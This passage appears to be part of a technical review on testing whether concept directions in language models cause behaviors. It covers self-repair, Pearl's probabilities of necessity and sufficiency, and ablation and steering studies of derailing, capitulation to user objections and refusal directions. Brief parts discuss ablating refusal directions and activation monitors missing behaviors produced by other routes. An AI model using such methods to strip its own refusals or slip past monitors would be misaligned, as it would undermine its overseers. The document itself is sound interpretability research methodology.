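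The method gave less clear results in a broader set of twelve tests, which covered the name movers and three other groups of heads. The score agreed with the measured repair in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to know the primary set of heads before they can search for its backups.

### Standing opposition or dormant backups?

The two accounts' predictions differ most when the core weakens only slightly. A standing counterweight would respond right away, while a dormant backup would contribute nothing, as in the intact model, until the core's signal fell below some threshold.

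Neither complete removal nor the co-ablation score can distinguish the two. Suppose a core outputs x = 1 and a later head always outputs 1.2 − x. The head contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 1.2 after removing the core sets x to 0, so its score is high even though it computes the same linear function in both cases.

The evidence suggests that the backups in GPT-2 small are standing responses. They already contributed 0.57 to the margin before any damage, and their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. The Mistral neuron is an even clearer case because its opposition is large in the intact model.

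The evidence is weaker for the typical component in Ahmad and colleagues' study. At doses of +½ and −½, the fitted lines were off by a median of 9 percent of each component's range. A true switch would contribute 0 at every dose down to 0, then rise steadily to 1 at a dose of −1. A line fitted to that switch at +1, 0 and −1 has a slope of −½ and passes through ⅓ at a dose of 0. It predicts 0.08 at +½, where the true value is 0, and 0.58 at −½, where the true value is 0.5. Both errors are 8 percent of the range, so a line predicts a switch about as well as it predicted the typical component.

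Ahmad and colleagues also report that adding a curved term to the fit hardly changes the slopes, but with doses spaced evenly around zero, the same would be true if the components responded like a switch. They acknowledge that other smooth curves fit the data better than a line and that their results don't rule out components that activate only under ablation. The connections between the core and the later components don't rule these out either, because a dormant backup would also need to receive the core's output.

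For three of the four featured neurons, including the one in Mistral, the largest error was under 3 percent of the range, which rules out a switch at the midpoint. So at least some self-repair comes from opposition that was already present before the removal, but how much is still unknown.

A better test would use many doses between +1 and 0, where a counterweight changes and a dormant backup stays flat. It should include the heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highest, since they are the best candidates for dormant backups, and hold other later components fixed, since they can make the response curve. In GPT-2 small, one head's curved response became almost straight once Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the suppressing head, because the first head had been receiving much of the core's signal through it.

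### Applying this to concept directions

None of these experiments removes a concept direction. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, Rushing and Nanda removed heads, and Gong and colleagues worked only with heads. Ahmad and colleagues call their components "directions" because each one writes along a fixed vector, but 49 of the 68 that followed the law were single neurons. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether there is a Hydra effect for features, and Ahmad and colleagues leave refusal to future work. The most direct evidence about concepts is the earlier finding that BERT's later layers partly rebuilt part-of-speech information after Elazar and colleagues erased it.

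If a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers may write the component back. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) shows a similar effect in the outputs of whole layers. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighboring layers was about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Phi did not show it.

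To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposing output grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction and so partly restored it. This happened most in the early layers.

The response also depended on the direction. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer as linear and looked at the directions that made up the largest parts of the previous layer's output. For a change of size c along such a direction, the next layer tended to add either about −c or about +0.5c. If an ablation removes 8 units, the next layer would therefore either restore all 8 or remove another 4, for a total of 12. These numbers come from an approximation for small changes, and the directions were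 not chosen for their meaning. Still, they suggest that a null result from single-layer ablation is weak evidence that a component is unnecessary, unless the researcher checks that the component is still missing a few layers later. The restoring response would also weaken an added vector, as Hahami and colleagues observed, so it can hide sufficiency as well as necessity.

Ablating the direction at every layer prevents this, but other directions can still carry the signal, including any copies of the concept that existed before the ablation. Later heads can also take over by using other information in the prompt.

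Even when a direction is ablated at every layer, later components that counteract it can reduce their opposition, because they can write to the output along other directions. Suppose a refusal direction raises a model's refusal score by 3, and later neurons that read the direction lower it by 2. Removing the direction everywhere ends both effects, so the score falls by only 1. That drop correctly measures how much refusal depends on the direction, but it understates how strongly the direction itself pushes toward refusal.

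Normalization may also hide some of the effect. Projecting out a nonzero component shortens the activation, so the next normalization step scales up what remains. Setting the component to its average value on inputs without the concept usually shortens the activation less.

Not all methods for measuring repair in heads work for directions. Comparing direct and total effects works best for late components, which write directly to the output. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the same may be true of a concept direction in the middle of a network. If its direct effect is 0.1 and removing it lowers a logit by 2, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives −1.9, which doesn't show whether the model repaired some of the loss.

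Freezing has a related problem, because a later head's intact output may already contain information it read from the direction. Holding the head at that output can therefore preserve the behavior instead of exposing the repair. Conditional co-ablation would be easier to adapt. Researchers could remove one refusal direction, then test whether removing a second reduces refusal more than it does in the intact model. A much larger reduction would be good evidence that the second direction had been compensating for the first, although it would not show whether the second was active before the first was removed.

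## How should the results be combined before a direction is called causal?

There is strong evidence that a direction causes a behavior if adding it at a strength typical of the model's own activations starts the behavior, removing it stops the behavior, and matched random edits do neither. A direction that passes only one of the two tests may still be a cause, but redundancy, self-repair, adding the direction too strongly, and damage to the model can all produce such a mixed result. A researcher who wants to explain the behavior needs more evidence than one who only wants to induce it.

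### Two probabilities

The effects defined in the first section are changes in rate, and a rate can hide changes that cancel out. If ablation stops a behavior on 15 prompts and starts it on 5 others, the rate shows only a net fall of 10. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematics of causation, defined two quantities that count individual cases instead. In 1999, Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, gave these definitions for a possible cause x and an effect y:

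- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that x and y both happened.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that y would have happened with x, given that neither happened.

PN is the quantity at issue in many lawsuits, where a plaintiff must show that the damage would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses a fire to show how PN and PS can differ. A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, so each has a PN of 1. Striking a match starts a fire if the room contains oxygen, which it almost always does, so the match has a PS close to 1. Supplying oxygen to a room that lacks it starts a fire only if someone happens to be striking a match, so oxygen has a PS close to 0.

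The two tests of a concept direction estimate these probabilities. For ablation, x is the presence of the direction. PN is the share of prompts on which ablation stops the behavior, out of those on which the unedited model shows it. For addition, x is the added vector. PS is the share of prompts on which the vector starts the behavior, out of those on which the unedited model doesn't show it.

Pearl also proves two results that match the OR and AND units described earlier. Adding independent causes of an effect lowers the PN of the original cause, because the effect can now occur without it, but leaves its PS unchanged. Adding independent inhibitors, which sometimes block the effect, lowers PS but leaves PN unchanged. Redundancy should therefore produce high sufficiency with low necessity, though an unnatural edit can produce the same pattern.

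A third quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the chance that y would occur with x and would not occur without it. Researchers cannot calculate it from the usual ablation and addition tests, because the two change the activation in different ways. They could measure it by comparing the same two values of the component on every prompt. In the two-dimensional example, they would set the component to 8 and then to 3, and count the prompts on which the behavior occurs at 8 but not at 3.

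### Running both versions of the same case

A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Usually only group rates are available, and many values of PN fit the same rates. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the tightest possible bounds. Let r₁ be the rate of the effect with x and r₀ the rate without it. If nothing else influences both who gets x and who shows the effect, then

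(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

with zero as the lower bound if r₀ is larger than r₁. The bounds for PS have the same numerators divided by 1 − r₀. If the effect occurs in 60 percent of cases with x and 30 percent without it, PN could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. It equals the lower bound if x never prevents the effect in anyone, an assumption called *monotonicity*.

A researcher can run a language model on the same prompt twice, with and without an edit. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the response depends only on the prompt, the model and the edit. The researcher can therefore see both outcomes for every prompt and count the reversals without using bounds or assuming monotonicity.

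The problem returns when responses are sampled, because the behavior may appear in one response and not in the next by chance. Pearl shows that even exact rates would not then determine a unique value for PN. Wang and colleagues sampled three responses per prompt with moderate randomness, so their refusal rates would give only bounds on PN and PS.

Greedy decoding can miss an edit's effect, because the edit can change the probability of a behavior considerably without changing the most likely response. It seems best to count reversals under greedy decoding and also report output scores or sampled rates. The reversals measure the effect of the edit, which may differ from the effect of the concept being absent.

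The comparison also has to start from the unedited model. Comparing a large positive push with a large negative one can exaggerate sufficiency, since some prompts would have produced the behavior with no push at all. Pearl gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether a room has both oxygen and a lit match or neither. Lighting a match in every room would start a fire in half of them, and preventing every match would prevent every fire. But the probability of sufficiency (PS) is zero, because the rooms without a fire have no oxygen and lighting a match there would never start one.

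Wang and colleagues used the same 50 harmless questions for both tests, adding an instruction to refuse everything when they tested ablation. This is a good way to choose prompts because those that elicit refusal differ from those that don't only in the instruction.

### A worked example with Llama 3.3 70B

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Ali Jalal-Kamali gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 everyday requests, such as comforting a bereaved friend. The model *derailed* on 42 of them, which usually meant asking for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali used half of the prompts to compute a difference-in-means direction for derailing at layer 40 of 80, and tested it on the other half. A panel of six language models labeled the responses.

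To test sufficiency, Jalal-Kamali scaled the direction to length 1 and added multiples of it at layer 40, at every token:

| Dose | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Adding the direction raised the derailment rate on these prompts from 40 percent in the unedited model to 86 percent, an increase of 46 points. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 0 to 86 percent, but the 0 percent comes from the largest negative push.

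Of the 30 prompts that the unedited model answered, 23 switched to derailing at a dose of 12. The reported p-value implies that no prompt switched the other way. PS is therefore 23/30, or 77 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 59 to 88 percent. At doses of 3 and 6, derailing responses rose by a net 5 and 10, so PS was at least 17 and 33 percent, respectively.

For ablation, Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, then exchanged the two halves of the data and repeated the experiment.

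| | First half | Second half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derailed without the edit | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 44 of 100 |
| Stopped derailing | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Started derailing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Derailed after ablation | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 14 of 100 |
| PN | 67% | 78% | 73% |
| 95% interval for PN | 45–83% | 58–90% | 58–84% |

The intervals in both tests cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. The first half shows the benefit of pairing the responses. From the rates alone, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability of necessity (PN) between 57 and 100 percent. Assuming monotonicity would have given 57 percent, but the two prompts that started derailing violate that assumption.

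Removing a random direction stopped 3 of the 44 derailments and started 1, so the effect of the fitted direction is clearly specific to it. However, removing a random direction is a fairly small edit. Activations at layer 40 have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1, so their component along a random direction is typically only about 12.1/√8192 = 0.13. The edit still changed the wording of 86 of the 100 responses, but a direction along which activations vary more would be a stricter control.

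Jalal-Kamali doesn't report a random control for addition. At a dose of 12, the added vector is about as long as the activation itself, so it could raise the derailment rate merely by confusing the model, since the "derail" label also covers off-task responses. This explanation is unlikely, because Jalal-Kamali reports that the responses stayed fluent and that the derailments at this dose were requests for clarification. Confusion explains the ablation result even less well, since it should have increased derailments.

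The study states the dose relative to the length of the activations, not the gap between the two groups of prompts, so it is unclear whether even a dose of 3 is natural. It also doesn't check whether a new probe can still predict derailing after the ablation, whether unrelated abilities suffer, or whether other directions compensate.

What the direction represents is also uncertain. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, predicted them with 72 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 87 percent for the 70B model. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, so the direction may represent the ambiguity of a request rather than a decision to ask about it. It could cause derailing in either case.

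### A procedure for testing a direction

These steps put the cheaper checks first. Each one prevents a particular false conclusion.

1. Fit the direction on one set of prompts, choose the layer and other settings on another, and test on a third. Keep all versions of the same question in one set. Otherwise, a direction that fits chance differences in the data may look like a representation of the concept.
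2. Add the direction over a range of doses, including the natural gap, on prompts where the behavior is absent. Testing one large dose can make an unused direction look sufficient, and testing one unsuitable dose can make a sufficient direction look inert.
3. Remove the direction at every layer and token, on prompts where the behavior occurs, then repeat the test with the component set to its average without the concept. Removal at one layer can make a necessary direction look unnecessary, and setting the component to zero can make an unnecessary one look necessary.
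4. Run the refit check on the ablated activations. If a new probe still reads the concept, a lack of effect doesn't show that the model can do without it.
5. Repeat both edits with several random directions. Match them by length for addition and by the amount of variation removed for ablation. Without them, it is easy to credit the concept with an effect that any edit of that size would have.
6. Measure coherence and unrelated abilities under both edits. A model that can no longer write sensible sentences has not specifically lost the behavior.
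7. If ablation has little effect, look for backups, for example by conditional co-ablation. This prevents the conclusion that a redundant cause plays no part.

A direction that passes every step may still carry a confound. The forum post's cosine check can help detect one, and Shih and colleagues' register test can show whether the model computes with the edited value.

The number of prompts limits what can be concluded from a null result. If ablation stops none of 20 instances of a behavior, the probability of necessity (PN) could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 instances, the upper bound falls to 3 percent.

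### A direction that failed before ablation

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) shows why separate data should come first. The study came before their ablation experiment on a 7B model. They asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then objected to each answer in one of four scripted ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time.

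Capitulation was difficult to measure. A program that searches for the right answer misses capitulation when a model mentions that answer while abandoning it, as in "it's not Mars, it's Venus". This method underestimated capitulation by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, compared with a judge model. An error that large could easily hide the effect of an ablation.

Aamir and Bin Adil computed a direction from questions on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation for resisting from the mean for giving in, and then averaged the differences. In a pilot with 52 conversations in Qwen, the direction predicted whether the model gave in with an AUROC of 0.81 on the questions used to compute it. On questions left out of the calculation, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. With 1,536 dimensions and so few examples,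 a difference in means can separate almost any two groups it is computed from.

Their validation protocol has four parts:

- They score each question with a direction computed without any conversations about that question, because those conversations are nearly identical.
- They shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the analysis, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
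- They use the same method to find a direction that should exist, which distinguishes prompts with an objection from prompts without one.
- They set a pass mark in advance. The AUROC must be at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the data used to compute the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| On left-out questions, at the best layer | 0.58 | 0.55 |
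| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Direction for the presence of an objection | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither model passed, so Aamir and Bin Adil did not run the planned ablation. Qwen's score was slightly above the threshold from shuffled labels, but the best of 28 layers could easily exceed it by chance. The perfect scores in the last row show that the method can find a direction when the signal is strong. They are less informative about weak signals, because the presence of an objection is very easy to detect.

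The null result covers linear directions at the last token of the prompt, in two small models. The pass mark is a sensible way to avoid interpreting noise, but it shouldn't be a general requirement for causality. A direction can be causally important even if it separates the classes poorly, as the results of *Centered Ablation* suggest.

Shuffled labels could also improve the ablation control. A difference in means computed from shuffled labels tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, so removing it is usually more disruptive than removing a random vector. If removing the real direction still has a much larger effect, the size of the edit probably doesn't explain the difference.

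### A causal check without a random control

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but Reblitz-Richardson calls the causal checks "preliminary, uncontrolled".

Those checks used 48 prompts and the 7B version of OLMo 2, an open research model. Removing one concern's direction at a single layer harmed the model's continuations for that concern more than for the other five, and the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction favored its own concern by 0.08 at a dose of 1 and by 3.59 at a dose of 20.

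Comparing the six concerns is a useful partial control, since general damage should affect them all. But Reblitz-Richardson did not test random directions, so it is unclear how large a gap would arise by chance. This is a particular problem for gaps as small as 0.12. The addition result is weaker because the largest effects came from doses outside the natural range. The paper rightly treats both results as consistent with the model using these directions, without claiming to have shown that it does.

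### What each pair of results supports

The table assumes that the researcher used separate test data and matched random controls, but has not yet ruled out the other problems.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | On these prompts, the behavior depends on the direction, and adding the direction at this dose can start it. | The direction carries a confound, or the edits act through a pathway that is dormant in the unedited model. |
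| Necessary only | The behavior depends on the direction, which is not enough by itself at the doses tested. | Ablation set an unnatural value or damaged the model. Addition used a poor layer or dose, or the effect was already at its maximum. |
| Sufficient only | The model can produce the behavior when the direction is added. | The direction is a redundant cause, later components compensated, the removal was incomplete, or the model doesn't normally use this route. |
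| Neither | These edits revealed no role for the direction. | The direction was poorly estimated, the edits missed the relevant layer, the test had too few prompts, or other causes hid a small contribution. |

The derail direction belongs in the first row, with the qualification that its sufficiency is best established at a large dose.

The "sufficient only" row is the hardest to interpret, because it includes both real causes and directions the model never uses. A second known cause can help to separate them. Suppose that adding direction a starts a behavior, removing a alone does nothing, and the behavior is also known to depend on direction b:

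| Role of direction a | Remove only b | Remove both a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant cause that is already active | Behavior continues | Behavior stops |
| Backup that activates when b is removed | Behavior continues | Behavior stops |
| Not used by the model | Behavior stops | Behavior stops |

Removing only b therefore distinguishes an unused direction from an active cause or a dormant backup. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to prevent a from responding when b is removed, as in the freezing test. The researcher also has to assume that a and b are the only causes of the behavior, because a third could sustain it in every case.

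### Should necessity be required?

The forum protocol described earlier requires necessity because a large enough push along a direction can make a model do many things that it would normally do for other reasons, as pushing along the valence direction did in the maze.

Requiring necessity excludes redundant causes, so Mueller would keep a candidate that passes either test. His rule makes sense for listing components that might take part in a behavior, because later experiments can remove mistakes from the list but can't restore what it omitted. The rule is too lenient for calling a direction causal, at least when the injected values are larger than any that occur naturally.

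Necessity isn't a safe standard by itself either. Pearl points out that explanations based only on necessity would include every background condition, such as the oxygen in a room that caught fire. In a language model, a component that nearly all activations share can be a similar background condition. Removing it may stop refusal, but it may also stop the model from writing coherently, so calling it a refusal direction would be misleading.

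Pearl's opposite example, for sufficiency, is a shot fired from 1,000 meters away. Such shots rarely kill, so their probability of sufficiency (PS) is low, but a shot that does kill someone still explains that person's death. Likewise, a direction that seldom starts a behavior could explain the responses in which the other conditions for that behavior were met. Paired runs can identify those responses, but averages over many prompts would not.

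A conditional requirement seems better than either extreme. Under it, removing the direction must change the behavior, at least after the other known causes have been removed. This accepts redundant causes and rejects directions that the model never uses. However, it depends on finding the other causes, and a model that has already lost several directions may be so fragile that removing anything else would stop the behavior. The researcher should therefore remove the other causes and then a matched random direction as a control.

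The appropriate standard also depends on how someone plans to use the direction.

A direction used to steer a model toward a behavior should be judged by its PS at a usable dose and its side effects. Necessity is irrelevant for this purpose. For example, any of several refusal directions may be good enough to make a model refuse. When the goal is to suppress a behavior by ablation, PN directly measures success. Subtracting the vector can work better than ablating it. On the same half of the prompts, subtraction at a dose of −12 eliminated every derailment in Llama, while ablation left 9.

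A monitor reads the direction without editing it, so it can work even if the direction is only a correlate of the behavior, as long as the correlation holds. But it would miss a response produced by another route. High necessity is evidence against such routes, and low necessity is a reason to look for them. In the derailing experiments, 12 of the 44 derailments continued after ablation had set the component to zero, so the model could derail without any signal along that direction. Finding out how often this happens naturally requires measuring how often the monitor misses derailments in the unedited model.

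Explaining a behavior by a direction requires the most evidence, because the claim is about what the model does when nobody edits it. The activation along the direction should vary with the behavior in unedited runs. Adding the direction should change the behavior at strengths within its natural range, and removing it should change the behavior at least when the other causes have also been removed. If the behavior has several causes, a direction can meet this standard with a low probability of necessity (PN), but the explanation is incomplete until it includes the others.
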